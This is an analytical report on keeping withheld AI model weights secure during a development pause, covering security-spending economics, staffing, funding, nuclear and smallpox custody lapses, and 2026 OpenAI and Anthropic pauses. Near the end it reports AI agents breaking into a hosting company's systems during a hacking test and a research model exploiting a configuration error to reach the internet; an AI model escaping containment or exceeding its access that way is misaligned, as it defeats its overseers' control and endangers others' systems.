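In 2002 Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb, two business professors at the University of Maryland, published a model of how much a company should spend to protect information. The company would lose an amount L if a thief succeeded. The chance of that, p(z), falls as the company spends more on security, an amount called z. The company chooses the z that minimises

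total expected cost = z + p(z) × L

It should keep spending until the next dollar would reduce the expected loss by less than a dollar.

The model assumes that the company knows L and the curve p(z), cares only about average costs, and makes one decision for one period. It also assumes that each extra dollar spent on security helps less than the one before, and that attackers do not adapt to better defences.

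Gordon and Loeb proved that, for two broad families of curves, the best spending never exceeds 1/e, or about 37%, of the expected loss without that spending. To see where 1/e comes from in a simple case, suppose the chance of theft starts at v and falls exponentially with spending z, so that p(z) = v × e^(−kz), where k measures how much each dollar helps. The best spending is then ln(kvL)/k. As a fraction of the initial expected loss, vL, this is ln(x)/x, where x = kvL. That fraction reaches its maximum, 1/e, when x = e (about 2.718).

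The ceiling is not a target, and the best amount is often much lower. Suppose the chance of theft over a year is

p(z) = 0.5 / (0.02z + 1)

with z in millions of dollars. With L also in millions, the best spending is 5√L − 50. All the numbers in this example are invented.

| Loss from a theft | Best yearly spending | Chance of theft that remains | Spending as a share of the initial expected loss |
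|---|---|---|---|
| $10 billion to the owner | $450 million | 5% | 9% |
| $2.5 billion to the owner | $200 million | 10% | 16% |
| $40 billion to society | $950 million | 2.5% | about 5% |

If a pause reduced what the owner would lose in a theft from $10 billion to $2.5 billion, the owner would cut security spending by $250 million a year, and the chance of theft would double from 5% to 10%. That increase would add $2 billion to society's expected loss. The cut would make financial sense for the owner, which even before the pause would have spent less than half of what society's loss would justify.

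Relative decay makes the budget problem worse, because a paused developer may need to spend more on security when it has less money coming in. Suppose better attack tools halve what each dollar of defence achieves, so that 0.02 in the formula becomes 0.01. An owner with $10 billion to lose should then spend about $607 million instead of $450 million, and would still face a 7% chance of theft. If it kept the old budget, the chance would be about 9%.

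The model's 37% ceiling assumes smoothly diminishing returns, so it does not apply to a defence such as a fully isolated data centre, which may give little protection until it is complete. If one cost $4 billion and removed an expected loss of $5 billion, it would be worth building, even though the cost is 80% of the expected loss. The model also treats all spending as new, whereas a developer that built its defences before the pause only has to maintain them.

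### What a withheld model is worth to its owner

The argument for a falling budget assumes that a withheld model becomes less valuable to the developer. Falling prices give this some support. TechCentral.ie cites Morningstar's estimate that the price of AI work at a given level of performance fell from $17 at the end of 2024 to 50 cents in late 2026. It also cites a finding by the research institute Epoch AI that models anyone can download trail closed ones by about four months on average. A model held back for two years could therefore reach the market when customers can get similar work almost free.

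A withheld model would lose the most value if only one developer paused. In a joint pause, customers might still pay well for it in month 24.

An unreleased model also keeps some value because it may be released later. Anthropic held back its Mythos model from general release in April 2026, and Nolan (2026) judged in *What Anthropic's too-dangerous-to-release AI model means for its upcoming IPO* that the decision could pay off in the long run. By November, the company was offering a later version, Mythos 5.2, to vetted organisations, according to Observer. A developer that expects to do the same has a commercial reason to keep thieves and competitors from getting the model first.

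Trade secrets can stay valuable even if the developer never releases the model. A competitor might learn from stolen weights how the model was built, and the developer may plan to use the same methods in its next product. People harmed by a stolen model might also sue its owner for failing to protect it. It is uncertain whether they would win, but the owner could face large legal costs either way.

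A listed company may also lose market value, but only if investors learn of the theft. At a valuation of $1.3 trillion, a 1% fall in Anthropic's share price would cost its owners $13 billion, more than the total private loss in the first row of the example.

The premise is therefore most plausible when a developer pauses alone, has little prospect of releasing the model and does not plan to reuse its methods. In that case the owner should at least consider deleting every copy, which would end the cost of guarding the weights and the risk of their theft. A developer that keeps the weights merely because storage is cheap has little reason left to pay for guarding them, but the risk of misuse that Nevo described remains.

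### Brundage and Ladish on developers' incentives

Two people who have worked at leading developers disagree about why companies spend too little on security. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, thinks the main reason is that security measures slow research. For example, if fewer employees can use the weights, fewer can contribute to the research. In *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*, he argues that no company is more than a few months ahead of its closest competitor, so a measure that halved the pace of research would be commercially impossible.

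Jeffrey Ladish, who worked on Anthropic's security team until 2022, puts more weight on money. In his February 2024 talk, *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, he guessed that SL5 might take about a third of an AI company's total budget, but stressed that he had no well-founded estimate. The share could now be much smaller, because developers' costs have grown enormously since then and defences need not become more expensive in proportion to computing.

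| | Brundage | Ladish |
|---|---|---|
| Main cost of strong security | Slower research and product launches | A very large amount of money, at least for SL5 |
| Why developers spend too little | Competitors are close behind, and a secret theft may cost the company nothing | A company that spends heavily falls behind those that don't |
| What developers will achieve alone | Gradual improvement that will not stop the most capable states | SL3, and perhaps SL4 at some companies |
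| Proposed remedy | Shared research and tools, with government and charitable funding | A partnership in which government takes a large part |

If Brundage is right, security becomes less of a burden in a full halt, because the company has no launches to delay and few researchers who need the weights. Ladish's account instead implies that security becomes harder to afford as income falls. Neither account considers that developers may also want to invest so that work can restart.

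A lack of revenue affects some defences more than others. A developer that cuts the number of people who can read the weights from 50 to five loses some convenience but spends almost nothing. It needs cash to pay guards, staff a night shift or hire specialists for an intrusion exercise. During a pause, financial pressure should therefore damage monitoring and testing more than access rules. Managers may see a short list of authorised people and overlook that fewer staff are checking whether anyone else has got in.

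Brundage's point about secret thefts also suggests that the owner's loss in the Gordon–Loeb example may be too high. Suppose the developer would lose $10 billion if a theft became known and nothing otherwise. If it thinks the public has a one in four chance of finding out, its expected loss from a theft is $2.5 billion, and it should spend $200 million instead of $450 million. Requiring developers to disclose thefts would remove much of that difference.

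### Financial strain and the loss of experienced staff

There is little evidence on how financial strain affects security. Companies rarely publish what they spend on security, and no AI developer has been through a long pause with a shrinking budget. Comparing reported break-ins at struggling and healthy companies would not settle the question. Ladish notes that leaked records from the US National Security Agency list many targets whose break-ins never became public. A company that dismissed half its security analysts would probably also discover fewer intrusions, so its reported break-ins could fall even as its security got worse.

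A useful study would measure defences directly by tracking staffing, repair times and detection of planted alerts at companies before and after budget cuts, and comparing them with similar companies that made no cuts. Until someone does this, any estimate of how much a cut weakens an AI developer's defences has to be inferred from how security work is organised.

Round-the-clock security monitoring requires a minimum number of people, whatever the company earns. A week has 168 hours, so if each analyst spends 35 hours a week on watch, a developer needs about five analysts to keep one on duty at all times, or ten to keep two. Suppose a team of ten loses two people in a company-wide 20% cut. The remaining eight can cover 280 of the 336 hours needed to keep two on duty, so one analyst works alone for 56 hours a week, a third of the time. During those hours, nobody can give a second opinion on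 an alert, but the budget report shows only a 20% cut.

Who leaves also matters. When Ladish was at Anthropic, its security team was two people working part time. By early 2024 the team had a few dozen members and planned to double again. In teams built so quickly, a handful of early employees may be the only ones who know why a control exists or which old server still holds a copy of the weights. They are also likely to get good offers elsewhere. Ladish believes many of the world's best security engineers work for US technology companies, which compete for the same people.

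A pause could make those offers harder to refuse. Technology companies often pay senior staff partly in shares, and the fall in Anthropic's value from $2 trillion to $1.3 trillion would have reduced a share package worth $1 million at the first-day peak to $650,000. A long pause with falling sales could reduce the value of shares more slowly. Some engineers may also find it dull to maintain defences around a model that nobody is developing, although others may stay because they believe the work is important.

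Redundancies also create a risk because someone who helped design the defences leaves knowing how they work, and may be angry or short of money. CBS News reports that Anthropic's filing already mentions outsiders pressuring employees into sharing sensitive data, and people getting hired under false identities. A developer that has to cut its security team should therefore remove the leavers' access the same day and change any password or procedure that depends on secrecy.

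Keeping the people who know most may be cheaper. A bonus of $1 million a year for each of the ten most experienced staff would cost $10 million a year, about 2% of the $450 million budget in the example. The company should pay the bonus for staying and for training a deputy, not for a year without reported incidents. Rewarding a lack of reports would give staff a reason to keep quiet about what they find.

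### Reserves, public money and insurance

A developer can protect its security budget by setting money aside before the pause begins, or at least while it still has plenty. At $450 million a year, three years of security would cost $1.35 billion, or 1.6% of what Anthropic expected to raise from its share sale.

A separate trust would protect security funding better than a "security reserve" in the company's accounts, which the board could redirect and creditors could claim if the company failed. How much better depends on the law where the company is based. Owners of US nuclear power stations build up funds of this kind during operation to pay for dismantling the plant after it stops earning. An AI developer's trust could pay named costs each month, such as a minimum number of analysts, an annual intrusion exercise and, if the company closes, the deletion of every copy of the weights.

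The timing of the trust matters because the developer will set the amount according to what it stands to lose at that point. In the example, a trust created while the owner has $10 billion at stake would fix spending at $450 million and prevent a later cut to $200 million. It would not raise spending to the $950 million that society's possible loss justifies. Someone else would have to fund the difference, or the law would have to require the developer to spend more.

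Government money could pay for part of the difference. Brundage recommends public support for two kinds of shared technology. The first, *confidential computing*, uses special hardware to protect data even while a computer is working on it, but he considers current versions unready for production-size models. The second is a set of freely available designs that let employees use and adjust a model without being able to copy its weights. Every developer could use the results, so one grant might improve security at several companies.

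Such grants would do little for a developer that cannot pay its night shift in month 20 of a pause. That developer would need regular payments, and a government might reasonably want some control in return. Ladish thinks governments could offer expertise that companies cannot buy, because state hackers are better at breaking in than the commercial specialists who normally test defences. He also warns that government agencies have been hacked themselves, struggle to match technology salaries and could gain too much power over AI. Paying for outside tests may be the safest form of government support, since it gives the state less control than taking over the developer's security would.

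A developer that expects a rescue may also spend less of its own money on security. A government could reduce this problem by matching the developer's security spending, so that a company that cut its budget would lose public money too.

Insurance is the weakest of these remedies. A payment cannot undo a theft, and it compensates the developer but not the people a stolen model might harm. Many policies exclude attacks by states, which are among the most likely thieves, and a developer cannot claim for a theft it never discovers.

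Insurance could reduce security. Suppose an insurer agrees to cover $7.5 billion of the owner's $10 billion loss for a fixed premium. The owner would then lose only $2.5 billion in a theft, so it would cut its security spending from $450 million to $200 million, and the chance of theft would rise from 5% to 10%. The insurer can prevent this by inspecting the defences regularly and raising the premium when they weaken. The insurer would then have a financial reason to notice decay during a pause, provided its inspectors test the controls themselves rather than rely on the developer's reports.

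## What long custody of nuclear weapons and other protected assets shows

Governments have guarded nuclear weapons, uranium and dangerous viruses for decades without selling them to anyone. Official investigations of three US failures found security weaknesses that had gone unaddressed for months or years. Repairs followed each time, but both nuclear organisations later had new lapses. The secret key that protects the internet's address system has a better record, with no known theft since 2010. All of these cases differ from an AI developer's situation, which limits what they can show about a long pause.

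### The break-in at the Y-12 uranium site

Y-12, in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, processes and stores uranium for US nuclear weapons. It planned to spend about $150 million on security in the 2012 financial year and had a long-standing reputation as one of the country's most secure sites. In the early hours of 28 July 2012, three protesters cut through three fences and reached the building that holds the site's highly enriched uranium. The Department of Energy Office of Inspector General's *Inquiry into the Security Breach at the National Nuclear Security Administration's Y-12* (2012) reconstructs what the guards did.

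Several alarms went off, but nobody promptly sent an officer to look. An officer inside the building checked with a camera that turns and zooms, which the rules prohibited because an intruder can see where it is pointing. The protesters appeared on the screen, but the officer did not notice them. Another officer silenced an alarm without looking outside. When the protesters hammered on the wall, officers took them for maintenance workers, who they said often came at night without warning. The first officer to drive to the scene noticed the protesters only when they walked up to the vehicle and surrendered. They could still take things out of their backpacks until a supervisor arrived.

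A fixed camera covering the spot where the intruders entered Y-12 had been out of service for about six months. Another security feature, which would probably have detected them at once, had failed, and nobody knew when. Staff had tested the equipment only by checking that it sent a signal. Y-12 rated its cameras "security significant" instead of "critical", so repairs could wait. Pantex, a nuclear weapons plant in Texas, rated its cameras as critical, and the energy department wanted repairs to critical equipment to begin within 24 hours. A senior manager at Y-12 first gave a limit of five to ten days and later admitted that this was only a goal.

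Managers made up for broken equipment by sending guards to check every alarm. One federal official told the investigators that cost could make this temporary substitute permanent. Another, at the agency's headquarters, thought that relying on it too much, together with false alarms, may have made the guards complacent. The report gives no count of false alarms, so their effect cannot be separated from that of poor training or unannounced night work.

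Money and staffing also mattered. In December 2011 the agency told Y-12 to plan for lower security funding, and the guard contractor ended nightly patrols inside the site, reduced others and planned to cut 70 posts. Repair staff had to install new equipment under an $85 million improvement programme without extra staff, and the repair backlog grew. A programme meant to strengthen security thus temporarily weakened it. The same could happen at an AI developer that uses a pause to rebuild its defences.

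Managers had received a daily list of broken equipment, but they never assessed the combined effect of the failures. The site still got high ratings because federal officials relied on quarterly reports based on the contractors' self-assessments. An outside review in May 2012 found a high probability of detecting intruders, but it covered only the alarm system.

After the break-in, Y-12 reclassified its cameras as critical within a day and began repairing them, though one failed again within days. The contractor cancelled the job cuts. Oak Ridge Today (2012) reports that officials temporarily suspended nuclear operations and asked the company running the site to explain why it should keep its contract. One guard lost his job, and the watchdog group POGO argues in *Guard Scapegoated in the Y-12 Security Debacle* that he took the blame for others' failures.

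Discipline did not recover immediately. The Department of Energy Office of Inspector General found that, during a later inspection, an inspector discovered a copy of a security test in a guard official's patrol vehicle the day before guards were due to take it. Y-12 had such problems long before the camera broke. In 2004 the same office reported that two guards had seen the scenarios for an exercise in advance, and it heard of improper conduct in tests going back to the mid-1980s. In 2005 it found that guards in the area spent about 40% less time on combat refresher training than their plan required.

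### The flight from Minot to Barksdale

In 2007 the US Air Force was removing the nuclear warheads from cruise missiles at Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota, then flying the missiles to Barksdale Air Force Base in Louisiana. A B-52 bomber carried 12 at a time, six on a pylon, or frame, under each wing. For the flight on 30 August, staff at Minot decided to replace one pylon with another whose parts were closer to their expiry date. They changed the movement plan but not the documents that crews used for daily work, which still listed the original pylon. The six missiles on that pylon still had their warheads.

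Four groups at Minot should have caught the mistake. In its 2008 *Report on the Unauthorized Movement of Nuclear Weapons*, the Defense Science Board, which advises the US defence department, sets out what each should have done.

| Who | Required check | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Crew opening the storage building | Confirm the status of every weapon before doing anything else, which takes about 45 minutes | Did not check properly, while others were already attaching the trailer |
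| Crew towing the missiles | Confirm what the missiles contained | Skipped |
| Crew chief at the aircraft | Confirm it again before accepting the load | Skipped |
| Aircrew | Check every missile on both pylons | Skipped |
| Towing crew at Barksdale | Confirm what the missiles contained | Followed the procedure and found the warheads |

Carl Levin, chairman of the Senate Armed Services Committee, said in the committee's *Air Force Nuclear Security* (2008) that nobody had missed six nuclear warheads for over 36 hours. A bomber had carried them more than 1,400 miles.

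The crews at Minot all believed that the missiles were unarmed, so they had the same reason to skip each of the four checks. If crews had skipped each check one time in ten, independently of the others, all four would have failed only once in 10,000 moves. The independent layers that RAND requires at SL3 and above could also fail together if everyone at a developer assumed that a certain server no longer held any weights.

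The shortcuts had developed over years. Crews had started attaching trailers during the first check to save time. A sheet of paper somewhere on the pylon had replaced the signs and orange cones around unarmed missiles. Crews handling bomber weapons had stopped signing for them by serial number at each handover, although crews handling warheads for land-based missiles still did. Some crews no longer understood the instruction to "verify" to mean that they had to look.

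*Report of the Secretary of Defense Task Force on DoD Nuclear Weapons* (2008) explains why nobody stopped this. The task force, led by former defence secretary James Schlesinger, traced the problem to 15 years of declining attention to the nuclear mission after the Cold War. The Air Force had broken up its nuclear command in 1992 and spread the work among organisations with other priorities. That year, each new bomber crew practised nuclear missions on 10 of its 12 training flights, but by 2006 crews commonly joined their units qualified only for conventional missions. Scheduled inspections had almost entirely replaced surprise ones, so units prepared hard for each visit and relaxed afterwards.

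US spending on strategic forces, a category that includes some non-nuclear programmes, fell by about 65% after inflation between 1990 and 2007. The US was also cutting its deployed strategic warheads by about 75%, so a large saving was reasonable. But the number of types of Air Force delivery system fell only from 20 to 13, and each type still needed trained people and correct procedures. An AI developer has a similar problem, because guarding one withheld model around the clock takes nearly as many people as guarding five.

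### How well declining attention explains Minot

Schlesinger's explanation fits more of the evidence than that of an Air Force investigation, which blamed a breakdown in leadership and discipline among a small group of airmen at the two bases. The Defense Science Board's investigators found confusion about the rules among other crews they interviewed. A government committee had warned in 1995 that nuclear experience in the bomber force would soon run out unless leaders renewed it, and later reports repeated the concern.

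But the task force also had wider aims. *The Minot Investigations*, from the Federation of American Scientists, accepts many of its recommendations but objects that others had more to do with promoting nuclear weapons than with handling them safely. The task force's account of decline is more convincing where it relies on training and inspection records than where it judges how much the Air Force valued deterrence.

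The Navy is a useful comparison because it also went through the end of the Cold War. Government Executive's *Panel finds erosion of nuclear deterrence mission widespread at Defense* (2009) reports that Schlesinger's second review found inattention across the defence department but credible stewardship in the Navy. According to the Defense Science Board, the Navy had kept a dedicated organisation for its nuclear systems, led by an admiral and almost unchanged since the Cold War. However, attention at Navy headquarters declined.

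A dedicated organisation may have protected the Navy, but regular use may also have helped. Its missile submarines kept patrolling with nuclear weapons, whereas the bombers came off daily alert in 1991. In 2007, bomber crews typically estimated that they spent 5% to 20% of their time on the nuclear mission, and they had come to treat handling the weapons as an exercise. Withheld weights in isolated storage would be more like the bombers' weapons than the submarines', since staff would rarely handle them and would not expect anyone to use them.

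### Repairs and new failures in the nuclear forces

The Air Force removed seven leaders and temporarily barred 90 people from nuclear duties. Three investigations produced 132 recommendations, and the Air Force had carried out nearly a quarter of them by February 2008. Arms Control Today notes that the Air Force's top military and civilian leaders also lost their jobs after further reports of mishandled nuclear parts and lax security. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Pentagon Review To Fix Nuclear Problems*, the reforms brought in more money and put all bombers and land-based missiles under one new command in 2009.

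These efforts had mixed results. Kristensen, in *Defense Science Board*, describes a review three and a half years after the flight that found progress but also serious remaining problems, and recommended fewer inspections. In early 2014, the Air Force suspended dozens of missile launch officers in Montana over cheating on a proficiency test. The Washington Times reports that the Air Force eventually implicated 92 people in a force of about 500 officers. The Defense Science Board's 2008 report had described the land-based missile force, where the cheating happened, as tightly focused on its mission.

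The defence secretary, Chuck Hagel, blamed "a lack of sustained focus, attention, and resources", according to Arms Control Today. ExchangeMonitor's *Nuclear Security & Deterrence Vol. 18 No. 45* reports that he planned to ask for $10 billion more over five years. Arms Control Today's *Pentagon Releases Nuclear Reviews* (2014) explains that he also changed the inspections to reduce the burden on staff. Standards had slipped before 2007 because there were too few demanding inspections, but by 2014 the burden of inspections had become a problem. A developer that responds to a lapse only by adding tests could overburden its staff in the same way.

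Seven years later, the department was still carrying out the recommendations of the 2014 reviews. *Defense Nuclear Enterprise* (2021), a report by the US Congress's audit office, the GAO, counts 175 of them. The GAO concluded that the department could not effectively measure whether its actions had dealt with the underlying problems. Closing a recommendation shows that someone has taken an action, but crews may still not be checking the missiles.

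### Smallpox in a shared cold room

On 1 July 2014, a scientist at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) who was clearing a cold room in Bethesda, Maryland, before a move found 327 old glass vials in 12 cardboard boxes. Six of the vials were labeled as smallpox virus, and tests later confirmed that the virus was there. Only two laboratories, one in the United States and one in Russia, were supposed to hold it.

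The labels suggest that the vials were made between 1946 and 1964, when such samples were ordinary research material. The FDA (2016) could not establish who made them or how they reached the cold room, which is in a building that dates from 1968. The FDA took over a division there from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) in 1972. When the world was declared free of smallpox in 1980, the FDA did not search all its laboratories for remaining samples. It missed another chance in 2003, when the US began a new programme for controlling dangerous biological agents. The scientist who found the vials had started using the cold room in 1992 and recalled that it already contained other people's material.

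Several laboratories shared the room. An expert panel quoted in The Scientist's *Smallpox Kerfuffle Reveals Biosecurity Problems* found that neither the FDA nor NIH had a policy making any one person responsible for all of the room's contents. The boxes also sat in a corner that staff rarely visited, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Smallpox find was among hundreds of other long-lost vials, FDA says* (2014). Because the vials were not on any list, nobody would have noticed if they had been stolen before they were found.

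This was mainly an old gap that became more dangerous, rather than a decay in security. The vials stayed where they were while smallpox changed from a common research sample into something almost nobody was allowed to keep. Withheld weights could go missing from a developer's records in the same way. An engineer might copy an early version of a model to a research server while it is still one of dozens of working files. If the company later decides the model is too dangerous to release, it may restrict every copy on its list and overlook that one. To find it, staff would have to search all the company's storage, including places where nobody expects to find weights.

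The response was also clumsy. The box reached secure storage more than five hours after the discovery, and one official carried it to another building by hand. The FDA then searched all its storage areas and created a checklist for departing scientists. A rule that took effect in January 2016, 18 months after the discovery, requires one named person to be responsible for each storage unit. Bernard's *Report of the Blue Ribbon Panel to Review the 2014 Smallpox Virus* credits NIH with rapid changes but notes that it still had to finish assigning all research material to named people. Neither the FDA's review nor Bernard's panel attributed the lapse to a shortage of money.

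### The signing-key ceremonies for the internet's root

The domain name system translates names such as example.org into the numerical addresses that computers use. Digital signatures let a computer check that nobody has altered the address it receives. These signatures form a chain that begins with one secret key for the *root*, the top level of the system. Someone who copied this key could help send people to false addresses with signatures that still looked valid.

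ICANN, the non-profit organisation that coordinates the system, has guarded the key since 2010 at two sites, in Virginia and California. The key stays inside devices built to erase it if anyone tries to open them. About four times a year, ICANN holds a ceremony in which staff use one of these devices to sign the keys needed for the next three months. Each site has seven volunteers from the internet community who can unlock the cards that activate the device. At least three of them normally have to attend. The volunteers come from different countries and do not work for ICANN, so its managers cannot order them to skip a step.

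Staff follow a written script, record the time of each step and write down any departure from it. ICANN streams the ceremony live and publishes the script, video and logs, so anyone who looked could notice a missing witness or an unexplained change. It also pays independent auditors to review the controls.

ICANN has still had problems. In February 2020, the day before a ceremony, staff found that they could not open one of the safes. ICANN announced the fault, had a locksmith drill the lock and held the ceremony four days late. Two months later, the pandemic kept volunteers from travelling, so ICANN held a ceremony with fewer people in the room and had volunteers take part remotely. It produced signatures for nine months instead of three to avoid repeated exceptions. In both cases ICANN departed from its normal practice openly and for a limited time, whereas the crews at Minot had let their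 shortcuts become routine.

ICANN also has a built-in reason to keep holding its ceremonies. If it stopped, the signatures would expire, many people would lose access to websites, and the neglect would be obvious within months. Nothing comparable happens when a developer stops checking its withheld weights. A developer could create a weaker version of that pressure by making all access to the weights expire every three months unless outside witnesses attend a check.

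About 60 ceremonies without a known theft are good evidence that an organisation can keep up a demanding routine for 16 years, but weaker evidence that the same routine would protect an AI model. The root key is a tiny piece of data that a device can use without revealing it, and ICANN can replace it if someone steals it. Model weights are enormous, must be loaded onto many processors to run, and remain dangerous after a theft. The ceremonies are more like protecting weights in isolated storage than protecting a model that researchers use every day.

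### Decline, scandal and repair

| Case | What weakened or held | How long it took | Who noticed | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Y-12 | Alarm response, repairs and patrols weakened | Months for the broken camera and patrol cuts; other lapses went back years | Managers knew of broken equipment, but protesters exposed the danger | Job cuts cancelled and repairs made; a guard test leaked |
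| Minot–Barksdale | Checks and nuclear training weakened | More than a decade | Advisers from 1995, then a crew at Barksdale | Leaders removed and more money; widespread cheating on tests by 2014 |
| Smallpox vials | The inventory never covered them | At least 34 years after eradication | A scientist clearing a room | Full search and named owners |
| Root key | The routine held | 16 years so far | Staff, who reported faults publicly | Small repairs and temporary changes |

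The two nuclear cases look more like repeated decline and repair than steady decay. The pattern resembles that of the simulated employee who became careful after each attack and then gradually relaxed. Formal rules and equipment could change within days of a scandal, but attitudes and honesty in testing took much longer to recover, if they did at all.

In a two-year pause, the faster changes matter most. The camera at Y-12 stayed broken for six months, and the site cut patrols less than eight months before the break-in. The shortcuts at Minot took much longer to develop. A developer might therefore lose working equipment and night patrols well before its staff stopped believing in the rules, although high turnover at technology companies could speed up the loss of discipline.

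Both nuclear organisations also benefited from a scandal that did little direct harm. The Y-12 protesters defaced a building and gave themselves up, and the Air Force got all six warheads back after the Minot incident. For that reason, the Defense Science Board called Minot a potential "just-in-time rescue". A developer whose first serious failure is the theft of its weights would learn the same lesson only after the harm was done.

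### How far the comparison holds

Investigators write long reports about failures but rarely study organisations where nothing went wrong. Suppose 100 organisations each guard something dangerous for 20 years, and protection seriously weakens at 20 of them. Half of those 20 have a public scandal, as do 5% of the other 80 through bad luck. Investigating every scandal would produce 14 reports, and 10 of them (71%) would describe serious decay, although it occurred at only 20% of the organisations.

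The Navy's quiet success became public mainly because the Air Force had failed. The root-key ceremonies are a biased example in the other direction, because an organisation willing to broadcast its security procedures is probably more disciplined than most. Some failures also never come to light. In the calculation above, 10 of the 20 weakened organisations go unnoticed, and nobody can tell them apart from those whose security held.

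AI developers have a harder task because theft can go unnoticed. Someone counting warheads will eventually find that one is missing, but copying a model leaves the original files in place. An attacker can also try repeatedly to reach a server from another country, whereas the Y-12 protesters had to be at the fence. However, a developer can reduce what it has to guard far more easily than an air force can. It could delete all but one or two copies of a withheld model, keep those offline and still use the model later.

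Governments also pay for nuclear custody without needing sales, which should make their security more stable than a company's, but the US still cut nuclear spending for years and told Y-12 to expect less money for security. A state may neglect an asset because other work seems more urgent, and a developer with a profitable product could do the same. Governments have a greater advantage in funding repairs. Hagel could ask Congress for $10 billion after a scandal, while a developer in the second year of a full halt might discover similar damage when it had no income to fix it.

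## How a pause can strengthen defences, and for how long

The US Air Force and Y-12 repaired their security only after a public scandal. A pause gives an AI developer a chance to repair its security before anyone steals its weights, and OpenAI and Anthropic both used pauses in 2026 for such work. But defences need upkeep, so the benefit of a burst of effort depends mostly on what the developer spends afterwards. In the calculation later in this section, six months of heavy investment can leave protection above or below its starting level by month 24, depending on later upkeep.

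### Security work that gets easier without a launch

Security projects often need the same engineers as new models do. Someone who built the storage for a training cluster knows which programs read the weights from it, and so which connections a security team can cut without breaking anything. That person is usually busy before a launch. Mathur reports that when Anthropic first moved staff into safety and security projects, most came from the teams responsible for pre-training, running finished models, and *reinforcement learning*, a later stage of training in which a model learns from rewards for its attempts.

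Extra staff can make a disproportionately large difference, because routine work takes up most of a security team's time. If a team of 60 spends 80% of its hours on alerts, patches and access requests, it has the equivalent of 12 people left to improve the defences. Thirty borrowed engineers who worked only on improvements would bring that to 42. They would be slower than experienced staff at first. Some would also need access to systems they could not reach before, which could briefly increase the number of people able to steal the weights.

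A pause also reduces the number of copies of a model's weights that a developer has to guard. During training, software regularly saves a *checkpoint*, a snapshot of the weights from which the run can resume after a fault. Once training stops, no new checkpoints appear, and staff can find and delete the old ones. If each storage location has an independent 1% chance per year of a mistake that exposes its copy, the chance of at least one exposure in a year is 26% with 30 copies and 2% with two.

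Encryption protects a stored model particularly well because staff can keep the key elsewhere. A server normally has to decrypt the weights to run a model, so encryption gives less protection to a model that researchers use every day.

Systems that change less should also be easier to defend, although there is little direct evidence for this. Each change to a network or an access list is a chance to make a mistake. When a system has little activity, a security team can also list the few activities it expects and treat anything else as suspicious.

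But a developer that uses a pause to rebuild its defences changes its systems more than usual during the rebuild. Suppose it normally makes 200 changes a month, 1% of them open a hole, and its checks catch nine holes in ten. At that rate, it adds about five undetected holes in two years. If it instead makes 600 changes a month during a six-month rebuild and only 20 a month afterwards, it still adds about four over the same period. Most of the benefit would come from a thorough search for holes at the end of the rebuild, because the system changes little after that and few new ones appear.

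Slow projects gain most from a long pause. To isolate a cluster from outside networks, a developer has to install separate equipment, create a guarded route for bringing in data and updates, rewrite tools that expect an internet connection, move the weights and test the result. This is much easier when staff can switch the cluster off. Even so, RAND estimates that reaching SL3 takes six to 12 months, and Anthropic has given itself until July 2027 to broadly harden its internal systems. A project on that scale would outlast any training pause of 2026, so finishing it depends on staff continuing the work after training restarts.

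### What OpenAI and Anthropic paused in 2026

OpenAI took its August measures after its AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a July test of their hacking ability. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company had also concluded in early August that it could not rule out a "Critical" level of hacking ability in Astra, a model it had not yet released. A model at that level can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. OpenAI paused all internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security controls.

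Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) adds that OpenAI's policy had committed it to pausing at that threshold, and that the company had never before paused development over safety concerns. OpenAI paused again in September, after a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access.

The table combines details from OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) and *Path to Astra* (2026), The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, and WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

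| Dates in 2026 | What stopped | Duration | Condition for restarting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announced 18 August | OpenAI's reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Two weeks | None stated; OpenAI used the time to harden and test research systems |
| Until 28 August | OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run | Longer than the two-week pause | New safety and security requirements in place |
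| About 20 September to 1 October | OpenAI's reinforcement learning and internal use of frontier models | 11 days | Testing, repairs and better monitoring |
| November to January 2027 | Anthropic's pre-training of its next frontier model | At least six weeks | Anthropic's satisfaction with its safety and security progress |

Each pause covered only part of the company's work. Anthropic's smaller research projects continued, according to the news agency IANS, and both companies kept selling models. The pauses therefore show what a developer with a healthy income does in a few weeks.

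Alongside the training delay, Anthropic put some finished models on hold. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quotes Amodei as saying that the company postponed general release of some models until it could improve the filters that detect misuse. It also limited how staff could use another model while it strengthened monitoring. Earlier in the year, Anthropic had held back Mythos for longer, from February to June, according to a post by Amodei cited in Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a commentary critical of the company.

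Anthropic moved dozens of technical employees in a first round of transfers. In the second, which Amodei announced on 30 November, it is moving more than 100 others, including some senior team leaders. Zvi gives Anthropic's headcount as about 5,300, so the second round is roughly 2% of the company. The transfers cover alignment (making models behave as intended), monitoring and safeguards against misuse as well as security, so the number who will work on protecting weights could be much smaller than 100.

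### One Anthropic delay or two

Anthropic's share-sale filing of 26 October and Amodei's essay of 30 November probably describe the same delay. According to Tech Trenches, the filing states that Anthropic had "recently" chosen to postpone pre-training of a new frontier base model "for more than a month". The essay describes a delay of at least six weeks from a planned start in November. Both concern the start of pre-training and give protection of the weights as a reason. Anthropic could well have decided by late October to delay a November start.

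Some details make it less certain that the essay and the October disclosure refer to the same delay. NDTV described the pause disclosed in October as having already happened, which could mean it was an earlier one. The essay also lists better alignment as a purpose, while the filing, as NDTV describes it, mentions only theft of weights and intellectual property. But Anthropic may have planned one delay of a little over a month and lengthened it in November. Tech Trenches treats the two as one, but that is a commentator's inference. Until Anthropic says otherwise, it would be safer to count one delay, because counting two could exaggerate how often the company has paused.

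Outsiders also cannot check the dates. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule or will see the day training starts. It accepts that something in the schedule did change, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. The delay is therefore probably real, but Anthropic is the only source for its length.

### Protecting weights and containing agents

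Much of the security work in these pauses aimed to stop AI agents from escaping their test environments. Only some of those measures also help keep thieves out.

| Main purpose | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
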